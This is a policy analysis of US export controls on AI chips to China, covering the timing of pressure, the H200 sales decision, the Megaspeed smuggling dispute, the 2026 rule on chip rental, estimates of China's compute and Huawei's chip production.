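Five conditions make it more likely that a government will withhold chips. They are a rough guide, not a tested theory.

A state applies pressure only if its officials think the stakes are high. A government that sees AI as a set of narrow tools has little reason to restrict the hardware, even if that view is wrong.

The state also needs an exclusive chokepoint. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, sets a strict test, under which a state holds a chokepoint only if buyers must get something vital through a single channel that the state controls. The study adds that buyers can protect themselves by diversifying, but lose efficiency by doing so. ASML's EUV machines pass this test easily, while server assembly fails it.

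For pressure to work, the target must be a long way from having a substitute. Market share is a poor guide to this, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which also considers switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new factories. A Chinese company that replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a Nikkei Asia report that large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to train their main models.

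A state needs the help of allies that sell the same goods or control another part of the supply chain. The United States could stop Intel's shipments on its own, but it had to persuade the Dutch government to stop ASML's. The foreign direct product rule reduces this need, but American officials still rely on other governments to inspect buildings and investigate companies.

Finally, the state must be able to tolerate the harm at home, including lost sales, opposition from the companies that lose them, and retaliation. When chips are scarce, companies lose fewer sales, but the risk that China will restrict rare earths is no lower.

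### The dilemma of timing

A government can put pressure on a rival that depends on its supplies, but doing so can reduce that dependence by giving the rival a reason to build a substitute. Waiting delays that reason, but the government keeps supplying its rival in the meantime.

An example with invented numbers shows how much timing can matter. Suppose that denying a rival chips is worth 1 unit in year 0, and that this value doubles every year as AI becomes more important. Once under pressure, the rival needs five years to build a substitute, after which denial is worth nothing. Without pressure, it will have a substitute by year 10.

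| Pressure begins | Years of denial | Total value | Total value if a decisive capability arrives at the start of year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0 to 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 |
| Year 3 | 3 to 7 | 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248 | 8 |
| Year 5 | 5 to 9 | 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 992 | 0 |

If nothing interrupts the contest, year 5 is the best time to start applying pressure. It is the latest start that still gives the government five full years of denial, and those years are the most valuable. Starting immediately would use up the pressure in years when it matters little.

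The last column covers the case where somebody develops an AI system so powerful that it ends the contest at the start of year 4. Early pressure then becomes the best choice, and a government that planned to wait until year 5 gets nothing.

The government does not know in advance which column applies. With these numbers, starting in year 0 beats starting in year 3 only if the government is about 97 per cent sure that the decisive capability will arrive in year 4. But that figure leaves out the value of reaching the capability first. If denial made a country more likely to reach it first, and doing so were worth far more than a few years of advantage, the government would need much less certainty to justify acting early.

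The case for waiting also depends on the rival doing nothing until it comes under pressure. If the rival expects trouble and starts building a substitute in year 0, it will have one by year 5. Pressure from year 0 is then still worth 31, but pressure from year 3 is worth only 8 + 16 = 24, and pressure from year 5 is worth nothing. China has had reason to expect trouble since at least 2018, when the United States cut ZTE off from American suppliers.

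Stockpiling also weakens the case for waiting. A rival that expects restrictions can buy ahead, as Chinese chipmakers did before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect in 2023, and keep using what it bought. Starting late therefore denies the rival less than the table suggests. The example also leaves out retaliation, lost sales, the cooperation of allies, and partial pressure, such as withholding chipmaking machines while selling finished chips. It assumes a substitute arrives all at once, but in practice domestic chips improve gradually.

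### Four American decisions

The table below compares the five conditions across three occasions when the United States tightened its controls and one when it relaxed them. The entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Condition | February 2015: supercomputing centres listed | October 2022: AI chips and machines restricted | December 2025: H200 sales allowed | November 2026: chip rental restricted |
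|---|---|---|---|---|
| High perceived stake | Yes, nuclear weapons | Yes, military AI, weapons design and surveillance | Lower, because American customers were moving to newer chips | Yes for Treasury and the National Security Council, less clearly for Commerce |
| Exclusive chokepoint | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distant substitute | No, China built a record-breaking supercomputer from its own chips by 2016 | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
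| Willing allies | Not needed | Not yet, the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 | Not needed | Helpful, but the US acted alone |
| Bearable cost at home | Yes, few sales affected | Yes, and Nvidia redesigned chips to keep selling | Trump thought selling was better for the US | Yes, despite the risk of mineral retaliation |

The United States has acted without all five conditions in place. In 2015 it acted although a substitute was close, probably because nuclear weapons were at stake and the cost was a few lost orders. In 2022 it acted before its allies had agreed to follow.

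The last two columns differ mainly in the rows for stake and cost, where the entries depend on who is judging. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and the government acted in all four. The years when officials considered restrictions and decided against them leave much less evidence.

### Why Trump allowed H200 sales

Trump announced the decision on social media on 8 December 2025. He wrote that he had told Xi about it, that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, and that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. He blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" chips for China. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

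The government's 25 per cent share made the decision easier to defend, but it was too small to be much of a motive, and Nvidia had far more to gain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the three months to October 2026. The government's share of that comes to $600 million, or roughly 0.05 per cent of what the federal government collects in that time.

Huang had discussed export controls with Trump in Washington the week before the announcement, and had argued for years that selling to China was good for the United States. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as also favouring the sale of American chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as more hawkish. The meeting shows that Huang had access to the president, but not that he changed Trump's mind.

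Many members of Congress wanted the opposite. The Senate had voted to give American buyers priority through the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed, but negotiators dropped it from the defence bill that same month.

Relations with China made restraint more attractive. Trump and Xi had agreed to their truce in Busan less than six weeks earlier, and China had just shown it could threaten rare-earth supplies. Trump did not present the H200 as a concession for minerals, so any role it had in that bargain is an inference.

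### The dispute over Megaspeed

The tightening of November 2026 followed a quarrel inside the government about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports the official account, given in a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected the company with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

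For more than a year after that, however, Commerce left Megaspeed off the Entity List. Unnamed sources quoted in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) say White House and intelligence officials had been urging Lutnick to add it since autumn 2025. The sources say he resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. Curi and Caputo found that, by November 2026, Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year.

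They also report that Bessent challenged Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting two days after the midterm elections. Commerce says no such conversation took place. But on 13 November Bessent made the complaint in public, telling CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

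Farrell and Newman's second condition helps explain the delay. The United States had the institutions to act, but the department that wrote the rules could hold up a decision that four other agencies supported.

Huang had resigned the day before Bessent spoke, after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. Curi and Caputo also cite a New York Times report that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The joint statement does not mention this and says the case passed to the Justice Department.

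### Why the administration restricted rental

BIS released the rental rule within four days of Huang's resignation. It said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, which advances in cloud computing had made easier. The announcement did not mention Megaspeed.

According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, BIS attributed its own rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called it unprecedented for the bureau to distance itself in this way. BIS had still issued the rule in Kessler's name. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the State Department also helped draft the new curbs. Marco Rubio was both secretary of state and national security adviser, so he and Bessent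 led the departments behind the rule.

The document is 132 pages long, and officials probably started it before the scandal broke, so the scandal explains its timing better than its contents. The scandal also weakened the rule's opponents, because Nvidia had just lost its chief executive and Lutnick was defending his own record.

Revenue was a smaller obstacle than in 2025 because scarce chips could go to other customers. Trump still supported some sales to China. On the day most newspapers reported the rule, he called selling China less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

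Congress was also pressing for tighter controls. Besides the bills on remote access, licence review and chip tracking, senators were considering proposals to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The Republicans then lost ground in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said in the syndicated article that NDTV published that Democrats were signalling they would push for stricter enforcement once the new Congress met in January.

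Trump left for Asia on 16 November to meet Xi, and the rule took effect on the day of their meeting. The evidence fits officials seizing an opportunity better than it fits Trump preparing to bargain. Asked that Monday about the divisions among his officials, Trump said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He also suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The timing could still have been a deliberate threat, since his administration had announced technology restrictions before earlier talks with China.

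### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and announced no agreement on chips. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips, although the new restrictions were a fresh source of friction, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

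Xi said the two countries should manage the disagreements they could not resolve and keep them from escalating. They agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship and to cooperate more on AI. Even on trade, where agreement was easier, the first official accounts gave no start date for planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's imports. The two countries still had to renew the trade truce by 10 January 2027, and their leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

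Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The two governments had discussed AI guardrails in May without signing anything, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In a Fox News interview the week of the meeting, Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. On 20 November he said that he wanted China to get only "older chips". He added that he would accept selling none at all, but that China would then make its own.

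*Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. That was four days after the summit, so the wish to avoid offending Xi may have affected when Commerce acted more than whether it did. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm linked to alleged Chinese spy* (Hindustan Times), Nvidia's board decided at about the same time to bring Huang back, and Trump said he had helped persuade it. A day later China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. Both governments had avoided a larger confrontation, and the rental rule remained in force.

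### Should the United States deny chips or keep China dependent?

Lutnick and Bessent's quarrel reflects a disagreement about strategy that began before either man took office. One camp wants to deny China as much American computing power as possible, while the other wants China to keep buying American chips so that it remains dependent on them.

The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is that the United States can only withhold what China still needs. Every Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips writes more software for them and hires engineers who know them, which makes a later switch more expensive. Its orders also pay for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. If the United States refuses to sell, Huawei gets guaranteed customers, whose experience helps it improve its chips and software. Trump's remark about China making its own chips is a short version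 of this argument, which Flynn had made in more detail in 2020.

Rented chips suit this strategy especially well because a data centre in Malaysia can end a Chinese customer's access in minutes, while a chip in Shanghai keeps working whatever the United States decides. The provider can also see how much computing power the customer uses. Singh's article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Someone who wanted leverage over China might welcome that, and would regard the November rule as a mistake.

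Advocates of denying access answer that Chinese laboratories benefit from the computing power now, while the United States may never use its leverage. A Chinese laboratory that rents 10,000 chips this year can train a better model with them, and cutting it off later does not remove the model. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The post is weak evidence on its own, but if it is correct, American hardware has been helping the companies that the controls are meant to slow down.

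They also doubt that sales hold Huawei back. Huawei seems to have trouble making enough chips, not finding customers. DeepSeek reportedly got less than a tenth of the Huawei chips it wanted. More orders would not quickly increase Huawei's output while its suppliers lack the best chipmaking machines and memory. The argument is therefore strongest if the United States and its allies keep those machines and memory from China.

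Much of the dispute is about whether China would slow its search for a substitute if it could buy chips freely. In the timing example, waiting makes sense only if the rival's effort depends on pressure. China's recent behaviour suggests that much of its effort would continue without pressure. When the United States offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027.

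That evidence favours denial, but China had already been under pressure for years, so the evidence cannot show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. The case for dependence was probably stronger in 2020, when Chinese companies had less reason to fear that an American supplier would stop selling to them. By 2026 a promise of steady supply would be hard to believe, because the rules for the H20 alone had changed twice in five months.

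Trump's preference for selling older chips falls between the two positions. On the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, Nvidia's best chips become 2.7 to 4.4 times faster in two to three years, so China would receive chips that much slower than the newest ones. China could make up some of the difference by using more chips and more electricity, so its disadvantage would depend on both the age of the chips and how many the United States allowed it to buy.

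## Do the controls keep computing power from their targets?

Chinese companies release strong AI models, and they seem to have trained some of them on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. Critics cite this as proof that export controls have failed, while supporters cite the same companies' complaints about chip shortages as proof that they work. Both sides conflate three questions: how much compute China has, how far its models trail American ones, and how much the controls affected either. Analysts can estimate China's compute by counting chips. The quality of its models also depends on researchers, data, money and how much developers copy from others. To measure the effect of the controls, analysts would have to compare China today with a China that had never faced them.

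### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies can import chips legally, buy chips made in China, buy smuggled chips, or rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated the computing power from each source in its April 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The article measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

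| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company filings and Epoch AI's sales data |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | A CNAS estimate for 2024 and a simulation for 2025 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | A simulation based on known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |

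These add up to about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide. ChinaTalk is 90 per cent confident that the true total lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Smuggled and rented chips are much harder to count, so ChinaTalk estimated them with Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a value for each unknown from a range the analyst finds plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The accuracy of the result depends on those ranges. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which schemes investigators have found.

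The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked from demand, estimating how many chips China needs to train its models and answer its users, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the total depends on an assumed rate of use. The workloads required only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which the author scaled up by assuming that 20 per cent of China's chips were working at any moment. He considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

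Estimates from the autumn are higher. In October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that also estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, it expected 8.8 million in 2027, with remote access growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes a further fifth of current supply to smuggling, which would be roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

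ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published a week after the American rule on chip rental, estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute companies can use to train the most advanced models. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips are in large data centres, most of them in the Malaysian state of Johor, while chips made in China tend to be in smaller clusters.

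Chinese companies can probably do a lot of large-scale training on foreign chips, though ChinaTalk doubted this in April because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A company can run the whole training job inside one foreign data centre and send only its data and instructions from China. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models this way, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

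Cloud rental was the largest gap in the controls before November 2026, and the one analysts could measure least well. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers how much they rented to Chinese companies, and none would say. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up reported deals to set a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents. For an upper limit, she started with all the advanced chips sold worldwide and subtracted those that their owners do not rent out and those that American AI laboratories use, which left about 9 million. She thinks the true figure is near the bottom of this range.

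### How many chips can Huawei make?

The most widely quoted figure for Chinese production in 2026 is 390,000 H200-equivalents, an average of two estimates from CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910C processors, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 and another 100,000 of a newer model, the 910D. CNAS converted both estimates to H200s by total processing performance. At ChinaTalk's rate of about 0.77 H100s per 910C, they come to roughly 230,000 and 560,000, so the higher estimate is more than twice the lower.

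David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. A B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance of an H200, so this is equivalent to some 210,000 to 540,000 H200s, close to the CNAS range. Huawei's output would be only 1 to 2 per cent of what the Institute for Progress expected the United States to produce.

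When American officials decided to allow H200 sales, they apparently thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to an unnamed insider cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Even two million would be about four times the CNAS figure. If officials believed this, they probably underestimated how much H200 sales would add to China's supply.

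In the end China kept most of those H200s out, so Beijing itself caused some of the country's shortage in 2026. By November roughly 600,000 of them had piled up in Hong Kong, about one and a half times Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

### Counting the same chip twice

The best estimates for each source overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. The CNAS figure covers one year's production, while ChinaTalk's 904,000 covers every Chinese-made chip since production began, including some from early 2026.

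A single chip can also belong to two categories. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia buys 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre and rents them to a Chinese customer. An analyst who tracks data centres counts them as remote access. Another analyst, who suspects the company sent the chips on to China, counts the same 10,000 as smuggled. Rented chips also count towards their owners' compute, so a chip that Oracle owns and rents to a Chinese company can appear on both sides of a comparison between China and the United States.

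Some chips counted as Chinese are partly made abroad. CNAS says Huawei probably obtained nearly three million TSMC chips for its 910B processor by using Sophgo as a front. Those chips add to China's current supply, but they are weak evidence of how many chips its own factories could make next year.

Converting chips into H100-equivalents also causes problems. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought almost 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents even though the H20 is well suited to inference. Chinese industry figures use a different measure, the exaflop, which is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives 2,576.5 exaflops for the year. That would equal about 2.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's total, only if the operations are 16-bit. The article does not give their bit length, and a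 chip typically performs twice as many operations a second at 8 bits as at 16.

### What is proved about smuggling

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A guilty plea is strong evidence, but the scheme was small. If the chips cost $35,000 each, $160 million would buy about 4,600, or 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips.

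Most of the larger cases have not reached a verdict. By November 2026 prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, over what the government says was billions of dollars' worth of smuggled semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The charges show that the government believes it can prove smuggling on that scale, but not how much more it has missed.

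Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of the quarrel between Treasury and Commerce, is potentially the biggest case. ChinaTalk reports that the company bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. At $35,000 each, that is more than 200,000 chips, nearly half the central estimate for all smuggling. But the size of the purchases alone does not prove diversion, because buying chips for a Malaysian data centre and renting them to Chinese customers was widely thought to be legal before November 2026.

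Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* says that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It cites a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed had either served Chinese companies from abroad or re-exported the chips to China. Only re-exporting them would put the chips beyond American reach. Nvidia denied at the time that Megaspeed had ties to China.

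The government has not settled the matter in court. When the Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation on 17 November, they announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Six days later Commerce, which can list a company without a trial, put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that an official linked to it. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

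The claims about Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, are a separate matter. He told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but named nobody. The Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports of his affairs, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). American officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. Nvidia's board said it saw no national security risk in his return, though its investigation continues, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. None of this is evidence that any particular chip went to China.

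The number of cases also depends on what the government chooses to pursue. HeadTopics cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, even though officials had flagged them as security risks. A short list of offenders may therefore result from little smuggling, poor detection or political restraint.

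### Checking where a chip is

After a legal sale, BIS has few ways to find out whether a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. It can send inspectors, but it has too few for the number of chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls depend on someone being able to check a chip's use after the sale and detect its diversion through another country, but provide no means of doing either.

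Location verification is an attempt to supply one. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

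If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Real networks are slower than these limits assume, so a chip that really is in Malaysia may sometimes reply late. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer unless someone extracts the secret key.

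A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The missing responses would alert Nvidia or BIS, but chips break and data centres lose their connections for innocent reasons, so an inspector would still have to investigate. Location checks make smuggling easier to notice, but they do not stop a chip from working in China unless its designer also makes it stop working without them.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, according to Hindustan Times. A few days later there was no record of how many diverted chips it had caught or missed. The most informative test would be to have a hostile team try to fool the system, since a trial with cooperative customers shows only that it works when nobody is cheating. Ansari describes this problem in a related technique, software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power and network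 use. The software was right 95 per cent of the time in cooperative settings, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work.

Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company training a model on a rented processor in Johor, because the chip would be where its owner said it would be. CNAS supports location verification but considers it "virtually impossible" to keep prohibited users from reaching chips through the cloud once they are in China. The American rental rule therefore depends on data centres knowing their customers.

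### How far do Chinese models trail?

Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as the best American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies release the weights of most of their models, so people everywhere can download and adapt them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the website Hugging Face. She argues that wide use brings improvements back to Chinese developers and lets them stay near the frontier with limited compute.

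The gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model only about 56 per cent of the time. But Heffernan also reports a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, significantly below the newest American models at cyber tasks. The cyber result may matter more for export controls than the Arena scores, since the US government's main stated concern is military and security uses.

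The lag is surprisingly short if the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, as the Institute for Progress estimates. Heffernan says the institute would expect that advantage to produce a 13-month lead, and that it attributes the missing half of that lead to distillation. In distillation, developers query a stronger model many times and train their own model on its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from its design instead. Better algorithms or uncounted rented compute could also explain part of the difference.

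If distillation is as important as the institute thinks, chip controls could be effective even if Chinese models lag only slightly behind American ones. American companies use compute to develop a capability, and Chinese companies copy some of it using much less. The Chinese companies would still need chips to serve the resulting model to millions of users. A Chinese developer that relies on copying will also have trouble getting ahead of the models it copies.

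Money is another reason for the gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, listed limited access to capital alongside limited access to compute. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would invest $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese ones. Even if Chinese companies could have bought any chip at American prices, they would probably have had far less compute than their American rivals. The effects of money and the controls are hard to separate, though, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to build data centres for them.

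### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Several Chinese companies say publicly that they lack compute. Hindustan Times reports that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts after the November rule that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

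Smaller companies seem to be in more trouble. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a Reuters source who said the rule could push Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, from November 2026 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases might grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other income, while Moonshot and Zhipu must keep releasing models to attract investors.

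Executives have reasons to exaggerate the chip shortage. It gives them an excuse for a late model, and complaints may help persuade Beijing to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. But Lau and Wu were speaking about publicly traded companies, whose investors dislike hearing about delays. The companies' plans to buy less suitable chips are also more convincing than complaints alone.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

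Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025. According to Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, he argued that they had given Chinese chipmakers determination and government support, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 to 50 per cent in about four years. Huang wanted to sell more chips to China, but his argument still deserves an answer.

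There is good evidence that China is developing its own supply of AI chips. Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to a brokerage estimate in Hindustan Times. UBS expects Chinese designers to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to early 2027. CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype of an EUV lithography machine, which it cannot buy from ASML.

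Market share is a poor measure of chipmaking, however, because Huawei's share would rise if Nvidia left, even if Huawei made no more chips than before. The number of good chips Chinese factories produce is a better measure, and the evidence on that is much less favourable to Huang.

Memory seems to be the worst problem. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of the stacks it makes are usable. Epoch AI also regards memory as the main obstacle to greater production and, according to ServerNews, expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia ships. The low SemiAnalysis estimate behind the CNAS average assumes that Huawei uses all the high-bandwidth memory it can get.

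Experts disagree about how many processors SMIC can make for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year, far more than Huawei could get memory for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic. It notes that export controls on chipmaking machines have kept SMIC at 7 nanometres, and that Huawei's own plans showed that its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than its best existing one. This might mean SMIC was struggling to make the better design in quantity.

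On either view, Chinese factories are short of something that the United States and its allies control, so Huawei cannot quickly supply more chips to the customers it gains from the controls. Huang's argument would be much stronger if the United States still sold China the machines, the situation that worried Flynn in 2020.

The controls have probably increased China's effort and reduced its output so far, but the extra effort may matter more later. CNAS accepts that Chinese production might be considerably higher if memory stopped being a bottleneck. If CXMT raised its yield from 20 to 80 per cent, it would get four times as many usable memory stacks from the same number of wafers. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

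### The world without controls

The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure because no other country has AI companies and a state campaign to build a chip industry comparable to China's. Comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 does not work well either. ChatGPT appeared less than two months later, and American companies then began spending much more on data centres, so the American lead in compute would probably have grown even without the controls. China was also subsidising its chip industry before 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened anyway.

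Individual refusals are more direct evidence. A House disclosure in November 2026 revealed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. An unfilled request of that size suggests that the controls do make a difference, though the companies might not have bought every chip they applied for, and they may have rented some of the same capacity instead.

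ChinaTalk modeled how much later China would reach a given amount of compute with the rental rule than without it, counting clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In the model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half of that compute, the delay would be around half a year.

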